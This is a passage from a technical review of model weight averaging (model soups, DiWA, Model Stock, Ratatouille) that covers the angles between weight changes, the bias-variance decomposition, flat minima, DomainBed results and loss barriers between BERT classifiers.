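| BERT-base, CoLA | 59.1 | 0.0 | 59.1 |
| T5-base, CoLA | 58.8 | 12.3 | 60.2 |
| T5-base, RTE | 78.3 | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| T5-large, RTE | 82.7 | 50.2 | 84.8 |
| T5-base, SST-2 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

(The paper's main text misprints the T5-base gain on CoLA as 0.4 instead of 1.4.)

Some of these gains are tiny. On RTE, which has 277 validation examples, T5-base answered two more examples correctly and T5-large six more. The uniform soups probably failed because the sweep included learning rates up to 10⁻³, which can move the weights too far for averaging to work. Wortsman and colleagues also suggest that the text models were not diverse enough, because the sweep varied only basic settings, not augmentation.

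A more recent test on text also found little benefit from averaging similar runs. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) used four random seeds to fine-tune a small model that chooses between written options. Pairs of these models disagreed on 9.5% of decisions on average, but the four-model soup was only 0.3 points more accurate than its members, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.3. For a second training recipe, averaging pairs gained 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.7. A seed soup can help on text, but the gain is small enough that a test of 743 questions may not detect it.

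### The angle between weight changes

To find out when averaging helps, Wortsman and colleagues compared the directions in which fine-tuning had moved the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights and $\Delta_m = \theta_m - \theta_0$ the change in model $m$. The angle $\phi$ between two changes satisfies

$$\cos\phi = \frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_2\rVert}.$$

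The angle between two models' weight changes is 0° if fine-tuning moved both models in the same direction and 90° if the changes are orthogonal. For each pair, "Model soups" also measured the accuracy of the weight average minus the mean accuracy of its two members, over ImageNet and the five distribution-shifted test sets. This gain tended to rise with the angle. Varying the learning rate, the seed or the augmentation produced wider angles.

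Several experiments support the idea that averaging is more useful when training is more varied. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned 50 CLIP ViT-B/32 models that differed only in random seed. The table compares one of their averages with three from Wortsman and colleagues. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then accuracy under distribution shift.

| Models averaged | Mean of the members | Soup | Gain in points |
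|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | 79.2 / 45.1 | 79.8 / 46.5 | 0.5 / 1.4 |
| Three seeds (Jang and colleagues) | 79.7 / 46.4 | 80.4 / 48.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 |
| Three augmentation strengths, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 78.7 / 47.1 | 80.1 / 49.8 | 1.4 / 2.6 |
| Three augmentation strengths, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.1 / 43.5 | 80.2 / 48.0 | 2.1 / 4.5 |

Combining all three augmentation strengths in a single run did not have the same effect. At the higher learning rate, a model trained with minimal, medium or strong augmentation, chosen at random for each image, scored 78.9% on ImageNet and 45.0% under distribution shift. Training it three times as long lowered both figures. The benefit seems to come from training the models separately before averaging them.

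A large gain from averaging does not necessarily mean a better soup. In the table, the higher learning rate gives the largest gain, but both its members and their average are less robust. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged an ordinary fine-tuned model with one trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. This average scored higher on ImageNet than an average of two ordinary models (80.0% against 79.8%) but lower under shift (45.4% against 46.5%), where the sharpness-aware model was weaker on its own.

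Differences in the training data can help too. The researchers averaged the image encoder of the original CLIP with those of six versions, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. On CIFAR-100, which was not used to fine-tune any of the six, the averaged model was 6.4 points more accurate than the original CLIP, although the gain depended heavily on which datasets they included.

### What an angle says about features

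A wide angle means that two fine-tuning runs changed the weights in different ways, but the models may still use the same features. Suppose a score is $(w_1 + w_2)\,a$, where $a$ is the amount of wing in a photograph. If one run raises $w_1$ by 1 and the other raises $w_2$ by 1, the changes are orthogonal, but both models respond to wings in exactly the same way.

A narrow angle does not prove that features are shared either. Suppose the score is $w_1 a + w_2 b$, where $a$ is the amount of wing on a scale from 0 to 1 and $b$ is the brightness of the background on a scale from 0 to 100. If two runs change the weights by (10, 1) and (10, −1), the angle between the changes is only 11°, but on a bright background the first run's score rises by up to 110 and the second's falls by up to 100.

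Random noise also produces wide angles, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly orthogonal. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the models were nearly the same distance from their common centre, and their deviations from it were close to orthogonal, as independent noise would be. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned weights with the centre plus random noise of matching size, ImageNet accuracy was about the same. Differences between seeds may therefore be mostly noise that averaging removes, rather than useful features that only some models have.

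Removing noise still improves accuracy. The average of all 50 models scored 80.6% on ImageNet and 48.9% under distribution shift, compared with 79.7% and 46.4% for a single model. Averaging two models gave more than half of this gain, and averaging five gave about 86%.

There is another reason why the gain might rise with the angle. If $N$ changes all have length $r$ and every pair is at angle $\phi$, their average satisfies

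$$\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2 = \frac{r^2\,(1+(N-1)\cos\phi)}{N}.$$

This is the variance formula with $\cos\phi$ in place of $\rho$. If the two changes are orthogonal, their average has length $0.71r$, so the soup is closer to the pretrained weights than either member is. WiSE-FT improves accuracy under distribution shift by moving back towards those weights, so part of a soup's gain may come from the pretrained model's features rather than from differences between the fine-tuned models.

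That explanation is incomplete. Wortsman and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to every model in the sweep with a range of mixing coefficients and plotted ImageNet accuracy against accuracy under shift. Both the uniform and the greedy soup lay beyond all the WiSE-FT curves. Moving the soups back towards the pretrained weights made them even more robust.

Model Stock uses the angle to decide how far to move back. Jang and colleagues estimate where the centre of many fine-tuned models would lie, given only two of them and the pretrained weights. The closest point they can reach in each layer is

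$$t\cdot\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2} + (1-t)\,\theta_0, \qquad t = \frac{2\cos\phi}{1+\cos\phi}.$$

The pretrained weights make up one third of the combination at 60° and all of it at 90°. In the experiments, this combination of two models was more robust than soups made from a sweep of 48.

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, separated the two sources of gain using a pair of fine-tuned CLIP models. On three shifted test sets, the two models had a mean accuracy of 41.6%. Averaging them raised it to 43.6%, and Model Stock, which adds the pretrained weights, raised it to 48.9%. Most of the robustness gain came from including the pretrained model, which had 47.2% accuracy on its own. When they instead searched for the mixture with the best ImageNet validation accuracy, its accuracy on the shifted sets was 47.5%, again lower than that of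 a mixture chosen without using ImageNet accuracy.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that closely aligned pairs merge best, which appears to contradict the original result on angles, but the two studies used different baselines. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared each merged model with the better of its two members, while Wortsman and colleagues compared it with the mean of the two. If two models score 80% and 76% and their merged model scores 79%, it is one point below the better model but one point above the mean. Wortsman and colleagues also left out learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, where a wide angle may mean only that a model has moved too far.

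The same 2026 study built a soup by selecting models on alignment alone. The method starts with the best model on ImageNet and adds each model whose average cosine similarity to those already in the soup exceeds a threshold. It worked about as well as the greedy soup and did not require testing any of the averages on validation images. A plausible reading is that alignment helps screen out models that do not combine, while among those that do, wider angles bring larger gains.

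### When a soup matches a prediction average

A soup gets the full benefit of its members' different errors only if averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference. For two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, let $\alpha$ be the share of B, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}(\alpha)$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\alpha)$ be the losses of the weight average and the logit average. Then

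$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}(\alpha) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\Big(-\mathcal{L}''_{\text{soup}}(\alpha) + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{Y\sim p}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\Big).$$

A negative value means the soup is better. The factor in front is largest for an equal mixture, at 1/8, and is zero at either end, where both averages are just one of the models.

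The first term in the brackets contains $\mathcal{L}''_{\text{soup}}$, the second derivative of the soup's loss along the line from A to B. If the loss is bowl-shaped there, the second derivative is positive, and the minus sign makes the term favour the soup. If the line crosses the top of a barrier, the second derivative is negative and the term favours the prediction average.

The second term measures how much the models disagree where the soup is uncertain. $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' logits for class $Y$, and the variance is over classes drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities $p$. The constant $\beta$ rescales the logits so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy. This term either favours the prediction average or is zero.

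For example, take two classes and $\beta = 1$, and suppose model B scores "airplane" 1 higher than model A does and "boat" 1 lower. If the soup gives "airplane" a probability of $p$, the variance is $4p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ the variance is 1, which in an equal mixture adds 0.125 to the soup's loss relative to the prediction average. At $p = 0.99$ it adds 0.005. Disagreement between the models therefore adds little to the soup's loss on images where the soup gives one class a probability near 1.

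The two terms are not independent. If the logits were linear in the weights, the soup and the logit average would be identical, so the expression in brackets would equal zero. The loss would still curve upward, by exactly the amount of the variance term. The soup therefore beats the logit average only if the loss curves upward by more than the disagreement alone would cause.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of models, at several values of $\alpha$, on ImageNet and the five shifted sets. When they excluded pairs that involved a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the approximation correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and usually had the right sign. In a separate comparison of random pairs from the sweep, averaging predictions tended to do better than souping on ImageNet but worse under shift. The approximation does not explain this pattern, because the curvature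 has to be measured on each test set. Lin and colleagues' conjecture about shared invariant features is one possible explanation.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that when they averaged the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, the features at each layer were often close to the average of the two models' features. This held even for models fine-tuned on different tasks. A feature that only one model has learned would then appear in the soup at about half strength. Across groups of three models from the CLIP sweep, the accuracy of the weight average rose with the accuracy of the logit average.

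### Where soups stop helping

Learning rate is the most important limit on model soups. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged a model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with one fine-tuned at ten times that rate, the error rose along the line between their weights. At moderate rates, both soups and prediction averages did well. At very low rates, the two performed about equally, but worse than at moderate rates, probably because the models had hardly moved apart.

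The benefit of averaging also depends on the pretraining data. The researchers repeated the sweep with a network of the same design pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a labelled dataset that is smaller and less varied than CLIP's captioned images. The greedy soup still improved accuracy on ImageNet, but by less. When they fine-tuned each pretrained model with five different seeds, averaging weights and averaging predictions both helped CLIP more. Broader pretraining may give the fine-tuning runs more useful features to draw on, but the researchers did not test this.

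Models in a soup usually need to start from the same pretrained weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports nearly random benchmark scores for soups of separately pretrained language models. Graph neural networks, which process graphs such as social networks, seem to be an exception. In *Enhanced Soups for Graph Neural Networks*, Zuber, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) averaged networks that shared only their random starting weights. They used gradient descent on validation data to learn how much each network should contribute to each layer, which improved accuracy by up to 1.2% over earlier soup methods.

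Wortsman and colleagues found that souping did not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They compared a soup and a prediction average of up to 20 CLIP models that differed only in their random seed. Both were more accurate than a single model, but only the prediction average was better calibrated. The soup's logits must therefore differ from the average of its members' logits, even though the two methods often choose the same class.

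Later results are more favourable, but they come from different settings. *LT-Soups* (2025) reports better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset in which some classes have far more images than others. Its soups combine models trained on subsets with different class balances, so the members differ in more than their seed. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) averaged checkpoints from the later part of a single run. Both uniform and greedy averages made confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong. The greedy average, which selects checkpoints by accuracy, was slightly more accurate than the uniform one, but its confidence was again less reliable.

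## Separate runs on the DomainBed benchmark

Model soups make use of models that a hyperparameter sweep would otherwise discard. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) arrived at almost the same method by asking which part of the error can still be reduced by averaging. Their method, DiWA, averages the weights of models from separate fine-tuning runs, whereas earlier methods for the same problem averaged checkpoints from a single run.

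They tested DiWA on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections, each divided into several domains. PACS, for example, contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same classes, and TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals from four camera locations. Researchers train on all domains except one, test on the remaining one, and repeat for every domain. The network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Ye and colleagues found that diversity shift dominates in all five collections.

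### Why nearby weights average like predictions

Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the checkpoints' weights and $\delta_m = \theta_m - \bar\theta$ the distance of checkpoint $m$ from it, with its direction. Near $\bar\theta$, the output of each checkpoint is

$$f(x;\theta_m) = f(x;\bar\theta) + \nabla f(x;\bar\theta)^{\top}\delta_m + O(\lVert\delta_m\rVert^2).$$

Averaging this over all checkpoints removes the middle term, because the $\delta_m$ sum to zero. The averaged prediction therefore differs from the output of the weight-averaged model only by a term that grows with the squared distance.

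Suppose a score is $u \cdot v$, the product of two weights, and two checkpoints have the weights (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9). Their scores are 1.21 and 0.81, so the mean score is 1.01, which is 0.01 more than the score of 1 from the averaged weights (1, 1). If the weights are instead (1.2, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.8), the checkpoints are twice as far apart and the difference is 0.04, four times as large.

### Four terms of the error

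The approximation lets us carry the error formula for prediction averages over to weight averages. For squared error, Ramé and colleagues obtain

$$\text{expected error} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The expectation is taken over repeated training runs with new random choices of data, hyperparameters and example order. The bias is the correct answer minus the mean prediction over these runs. The variance measures how widely the predictions of single runs vary around that mean. The covariance, which equals $\rho\sigma^2$ in the notation of the earlier variance formula, measures how much the predictions of two runs deviate from the mean in the same direction. The last term depends on $\bar\Delta^2$, the expected squared distance between the average and the checkpoint farthest from it.

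The formula assumes that all members come from the same distribution. Checkpoints from one run meet this condition if we list them in random order, which doesn't change their average. The formula therefore also covers the older methods, which average checkpoints from a single run.

The table uses invented numbers for an average of 20 checkpoints, with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.10.

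| Checkpoints | Bias² | Variance part | Covariance part | Distance term | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.04 | 0.100 | none | none | 0.140 |
| Near copies, covariance 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.121 |
| Moderately different, covariance 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| Very different, covariance 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.100 | 0.164 |

With 20 checkpoints, the variance term is already small, and most of the error that averaging can still remove comes from covariance. More varied training lowers the covariance, but it also tends to move the weights further apart. In the last row, the distance term adds more error than the extra diversity removes.

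*The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) applies the decomposition to medical images from different hospitals but subtracts the covariance, which would make agreement between models an advantage. In the derivation by Ramé and colleagues, covariance adds to the error.

The formula does not give the size or even the sign of the distance term, so we cannot use it to determine in advance how much the runs can be allowed to differ. Ramé and colleagues therefore settled for the practical condition that the checkpoints be linearly connected. All runs start from the same encoder and the same output layer, and their hyperparameters come from narrow ranges. The learning rate, for example, is 1, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵.

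### Diversity against distance

Ramé and colleagues measure diversity by dividing the number of images that only one of two models misclassifies by the number that both misclassify. If two models each misclassify 300 of 1,000 images and share 200 of these errors, the ratio is (100 + 100)/200 = 1. If they share only 150, it is 300/150 = 2. The ratio also depends on accuracy. Independent errors give a ratio of 4.7 when both models have an error rate of 30%, and 18 when both have an error rate of 10%. The ratio is therefore best suited to comparing models of similar accuracy.

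They used the ratio on OfficeHome, a dataset of images of everyday objects, with artistic pictures as the test domain. When they averaged the weights of two to nine models, the gain over the members' mean accuracy rose with the ratio. The rise was steeper with more models, which fits the formula, since the factor $(M-1)/M$ in front of the covariance grows from 1/2 at $M=2$ to 8/9 at $M=9$.

Checkpoints from separate runs had higher ratios than checkpoints from one run. Ramé and colleagues then took 60 checkpoints from one good run and 60 from separate runs, ranked each group by validation accuracy, and averaged the best $M$. Both groups started at the same accuracy and improved as $M$ grew, but the separate runs improved more.

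The advantage disappears if the runs differ too much. The table shows accuracy on the same test domain, where a single model scored 62.9%.

| Start of the output layer | Hyperparameters | Weights, 20 runs | Predictions, 20 runs | Weights, 60 runs | Predictions, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | narrow ranges | 67.3% | 66.1% | 67.7% | 66.5% |
| different | narrow ranges | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
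| shared | extreme ranges | 56.6% | 64.3% | 59.5% | 64.7% |

Initializing the output layers differently gave the most accurate prediction average in the table, at 68.5%, so the extra diversity helped prediction averaging. But the different initializations made the weight average less accurate, even though all the encoders had started from the same pretrained weights.

The extreme ranges allowed learning rates up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, six times the highest rate in the narrow range. Some of these runs produced poor models, which also lowered the accuracy of the prediction average, by 1.8 points with 20 runs, while the weight average lost 10.7 points.

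### One run or twenty

Ramé and colleagues got the best results by first training only the output layer while keeping the encoder fixed, a step called linear probing, and then starting every run with that trained layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the test domains of each collection.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
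| One model | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Weights along one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Predictions of 20 runs | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| Weights of 20 runs | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Weights of 60 runs | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

Averaging along one run gained 1.5 points over a single model, and averaging 20 separate runs added only 0.5 more. On VLCS and TerraIncognita, using separate runs added nothing. Averaging five separate runs gave a mean of 67.1%, the same as averaging along one run.

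With a randomly initialized output layer, going from one run to 20 raised accuracy even less, from 66.6% to 66.8%. Linear probing alone raised the accuracy of single models from 64.6% to 65.6%, a larger gain than the separate runs gave in either setting. When the runs started from linear probing, selecting them greedily made little difference to mean accuracy.

Sixty runs brought another 0.4 points. They used three different splits of the training data, so this gain reflects more varied data as well as more runs.

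The comparison does not count DiWA's extra training against it, because the single model and the one-run average were each the best of 20 runs. Someone who has already finished a sweep can therefore gain half a point without more training. It is harder to justify 19 additional runs for that gain alone.

DiWA also seems to improve the network's features. Ramé and colleagues retrained only the output layer on a fifth of OfficeHome's artistic pictures. Accuracy on that domain was 68.0% with an encoder from ordinary fine-tuning and 70.4% with one averaged from 20 runs.

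### Different objectives and different starting tasks

If narrow hyperparameter ranges limit diversity, the runs can also differ in training method. Ramé and colleagues tried two alternatives to ordinary training on OfficeHome. Interdomain Mixup blends images from different domains, and CORAL trains the network to give its features similar statistics in each domain. On the artistic pictures, the average of 20 runs scored 67.3% with ordinary training, 67.8% with Mixup and 67.7% with CORAL. Averaging runs from all three methods scored 68.4%, or 69.1% when the runs also came from all three data splits. The improvement over Mixup alone is about as large as the variation between data splits, so this is weak evidence that combining methods helps, but it shows that models trained with different objectives can remain linearly connected.

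Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Model Ratatouille*, varied the starting weights instead. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on different auxiliary tasks, gave all the copies the same output layer, fine-tuned each on the target task, and averaged their weights. For each of the other four DomainBed datasets, four of the 20 OfficeHome runs started from a copy fine-tuned on that dataset. The last four runs started directly from the ImageNet weights.

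The weight average of 20 such runs scored 68.1% across DomainBed, compared with 67.6% for DiWA. With 60 runs, the scores were 68.3% and 68.0%. The auxiliary tasks did not improve single models overall. The run with the best validation accuracy scored 65.6% with or without them, gaining 3.1 points on PACS but losing 3.7 on TerraIncognita. Even on TerraIncognita, the weight average scored 51.8%, slightly better than DiWA's. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from differences between the averaged models.

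The order of the steps also matters. Averaging the auxiliary models first and then fine-tuning from that average reached only 65.8%. Starting every run from the same point loses much of the diversity from the auxiliary tasks.

Models from these more varied starts were still usually linearly connected, with some exceptions. On TerraIncognita and on Camelyon, a medical dataset, accuracy dropped along the line between two models if one had started from RxRx, another medical dataset. The same RxRx start helped on OfficeHome. The researchers suggest that either the auxiliary task or the target task has to resemble the pretraining task for the models to stay connected.

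Pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, is another source of diversity. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses it for soups of networks that locate objects from camera images. In an ordinary soup, the candidates stayed so close to the pretrained model that averaging them offered little benefit, even though no loss barrier separated them.

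Researchers still disagree about how much diversity contributes under distribution shift. Ratatouille's average was most accurate on OfficeHome's artistic pictures when about half the runs had started from DomainNet, and accuracy on the training domains did not predict this. Abe and colleagues, by contrast, found that deep ensembles' accuracy on shifted data depended largely on their accuracy on ordinary data. Yunis cites recent studies on each side. In one, an ensemble of small networks clearly beat a larger network under shift, although the two did equally well on ordinary data. In another, from 2026, improving the training of individual members helped more than adding members.

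### Correlation shift and shared features

DiWA's decomposition comes with an account of which shifts averaging can handle. Let $f_S(x)$ be the correct answer in the training data, $f_T(x)$ the correct answer in the new data, and $\bar f(x)$ the mean prediction over all possible runs. If the runs fit the training data well on average, the squared bias on the new data is approximately

$$\int_{\text{familiar } x} (f_T - f_S)^2\,q(x)\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{unfamiliar } x} (f_T - \bar f)^2\,q(x)\,dx,$$

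where $q$ is the distribution of the new inputs. The first integral is the correlation shift. Every run has learned the old answer, so their average gives the old answer too. The second integral covers inputs that never occur in training. Diversity shift can therefore add bias as well, and averaging does not remove that part.

Diversity shift also raises the variance, which averaging does reduce. To show this, Ramé and colleagues treated a very wide network as a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty has an exact formula. If the training images $x_i$ have little in common with one another, the variance is about

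$$\text{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i K(x,x_i)^2,$$

where $K$ measures the similarity of two images and $\lambda$ is the similarity of a training image to itself. Set $K(x,x)$ and $\lambda$ to 1. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to one training image and 0 to the rest has a variance of 0.19. If the similarity is only 0.3, the variance is 0.91. Labels do not appear in the formula, so giving familiar images new labels leaves the variance unchanged. Real fine-tuned networks meet these assumptions only roughly.

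The researchers tested this on ColoredMNIST, the two-colour digit test in which the link between colour and label reverses. On the reversed data, a single model scored 10.3%. Averaging the predictions of 20 models gave 9.9%, and averaging their weights gave 10.6%. IRM, a method designed to find invariant features, scored 58.5% when the researchers chose its settings with data from the test domain, but 10.2% otherwise.

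This account is consistent with Lin and colleagues' results with 32 colour patches once we consider how many runs share each feature. The results seem to contradict it because averaging helped even though familiar colours no longer predicted the label.

Suppose each run relies on one spurious feature, picked at random from a large set. For a given image, the run scores the correct class 1 if its feature still works and 0 if the feature misleads. If a share $s$ of the features mislead on this image, the mean score over all runs is $1-s$. The expected squared error of one run is $s$, the sum of the squared bias $s^2$ and the variance $s(1-s)$. At $s = 0.25$, the squared bias is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875. Averaging many independent runs removes the variance, which is three quarters of the error, and gives the correct class a score of 0.75.

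If the set contains only one feature and that feature misleads, $s$ is 1, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0, so averaging does not reduce the error. This is the case in ColoredMNIST, where all runs learn the same spurious feature. The colour patches are much closer to the case of many features that only some runs learn, which produce variance rather than bias.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "bias". Lin and colleagues call reliance on any spurious feature a kind of bias, so they describe averaging as a way to reduce failures due to bias. In DiWA's formula, bias is only the error that remains in the mean over all runs.

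The kind of shift also depends on what we count as the input. If the input is a single patch, its colour is familiar but the colour's relation to the digit has changed, which is a correlation shift. If the input is the whole image, a test image can combine colours that were associated with different digits in training. No training image has such a combination, so the image is unfamiliar and falls under the second integral. The claim that averaging cannot repair correlation shift is right for ColoredMNIST, then, but too broad for spurious features in general.

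Lin and colleagues also object that the decomposition cannot explain why weight averages often beat prediction averages under distribution shift. The criticism is fair, because in the formula the two differ only by a distance term of unknown sign.

### The dispute about flat minima

Before DiWA, the leading explanation for the success of weight averaging was flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Cha and colleagues developed SWAD, which averages many checkpoints along one run and held the DomainBed record at 66.9%. They supported it with a bound that, in simplified form, reads

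$$\text{error on new data} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Div}(p,q) + \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta+\epsilon) + \text{a complexity term}.$$

Here $\text{Div}(p,q)$ measures how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs, and the second term is the highest training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$. Averaged weights tend to lie in flatter regions, which lowers the second term.

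Ramé and colleagues raise three objections. The first is that flatness leaves the divergence term untouched, so the bound promises the same benefit with or without a distribution shift. The other two come from experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for flat minima directly. On OfficeHome, SAM found minima about as flat as those of weight averaging, but its accuracy on the test domain was lower. Combining the two gave the flattest minima of all and still did worse than averaging alone. Cha and colleagues' own DomainBed results follow the same pattern:

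| | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 65.5% |

Checkpoints from a SAM run were less diverse, making more similar errors than checkpoints from an ordinary run, which may explain why averaging them helped less. DiWA's accuracy on OfficeHome's artistic pictures also fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.7%, when its runs used SAM.

These results are strong evidence that flatness does not explain the whole gain. Flatness may still contribute, since SAM improved single models by 1.2 points. Xu reports that combining SAM with weight averaging gave better results on digits and on two of the DomainBed collections, although much of that work gave the models a few labelled images from the new domain.

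Later work has not settled the question. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better robustness and calibration. They conclude that flatness depends on the function a network has learned and is not a general sign of quality. *DGSAM* (2025) defends a narrower version of the idea, that the loss must be flat in each training domain separately, because the total loss can look flat where one domain's loss rises steeply and another's falls. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) still describes finding flat minima as the purpose of model averaging.

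Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give another account, in which averaging strengthens the directions of weight change that the models share and weakens noisy ones. This is compatible with DiWA's decomposition if the noisy directions cause the scatter in the runs' predictions. The account does not explain why models with more varied objectives or starting tasks should produce better averages.

*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) connects flatness with the distance between models. It bounds the error of an average of models fine-tuned on different tasks. Longer training lowers one part of the bound, the error on the training data. The other part measures how much the merged model would change if one training example changed, and it grows in proportion to the number of training steps and the square of the learning rate. Li and colleagues credit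 SAM with reducing this part by making the loss smoother. In their experiments, training for more steps improved the merged model for some networks and harmed it for others. DomainBed runs all train on one task, so the theory does not apply to them directly, but it gives a similar reason to avoid high learning rates.

### DomainBed results in newer work

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) still names SWAD among the methods that set the state of the art on DomainBed. But part of SWAD's lead over ordinary training reflects a weak baseline. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists SWAD at 50.0% on TerraIncognita and ordinary training at 46.1%, the figure that most comparisons use. The paper's own run of ordinary training reached 49.0%, which cuts SWAD's advantage from 3.9 points to 1.0. On OfficeHome the advantage shrank less, from 4.1 points to 3.5.

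Better pretraining can matter far more than averaging. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, reached 97.0% accuracy on art, cartoons, photographs and sketches without training on the task. DiWA's average of 60 networks scored 89.0% on PACS, which has the same four domains.

Whether such models generalize to unfamiliar kinds of images is less clear. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP does well on drawings and other renditions largely because its training data contained many of them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) therefore proposed harder tests and evaluated CLIP on 33 datasets. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it less accurate on the datasets that differed most from ImageNet.

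This overlap cannot explain the differences between DiWA, SWAD and ordinary training, because all three start from the same ImageNet weights. However, some of WiSE-FT's gains on paintings and sketches may come from CLIP's earlier training on such pictures.

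## Text classifiers that cannot be averaged

In the DomainBed experiments, weight averaging failed when the runs used very different learning rates or started from different output layers. Averaging can also fail for text classifiers that differ only in their random seed. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found loss barriers between such classifiers. Classifiers on opposite sides of a barrier also handled unusual sentences differently.

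### Same settings, different seeds

All the classifiers started from the same pretrained BERT model. One hundred were fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Another hundred were fine-tuned on QQP, the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and 48 on CoLA, the grammar task from the model-soup experiments. Within each task, the seed changed the order of the training examples and, on MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the output layer.

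The models for each task scored almost the same on ordinary test data, so the researchers looked for differences using diagnostic sets, which contain examples where a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. The diagnostic set for MNLI is HANS. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks whether the words match accepts both. Another part of HANS tests for a syntactic shortcut, accepting any sentence that appears as a complete clause in the first one. For example, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" contains "the dog barked" but does not imply it.

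For each pair of models, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at steps of one tenth along the line between their weights, using 512 random examples. They first compared the five MNLI models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Models from the same group connected well, but between models from different groups, the loss on MNLI rose and accuracy fell.

The loss barrier appeared on ordinary MNLI data but not on HANS. Between two of the bad models, the HANS loss even fell clearly towards the middle of the line. Averaging models within the weaker group might therefore improve robustness, although lower loss did not consistently mean higher accuracy.

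### From barriers to clusters

To group all the models, the researchers needed a distance between each pair. The height of the barrier is one option, but it can miss a hump inside a valley. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. No point lies above the ends, so the barrier height is zero, yet a hump of 0.15 separates the two low points. The convexity gap is the greatest barrier height on any part of the line:

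$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\theta,\,\theta'\ \text{on the line}} \mathrm{BH}(\theta,\theta'),$$

where BH is the barrier height, here measured from a straight line between the losses at the two ends. In the example, the gap is 0.15. The average of the two models still has a lower loss than either, so a convexity gap does not always mean that averaging does harm.

Grouping the models by this distance gave two clusters on each task. The table shows each cluster's mean scores, with standard deviations for clusters of more than one model.

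| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
| HANS, word overlap, accuracy | 30.1 ± 11.0 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |
| QQP, F1 score | 87.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 0.2 |
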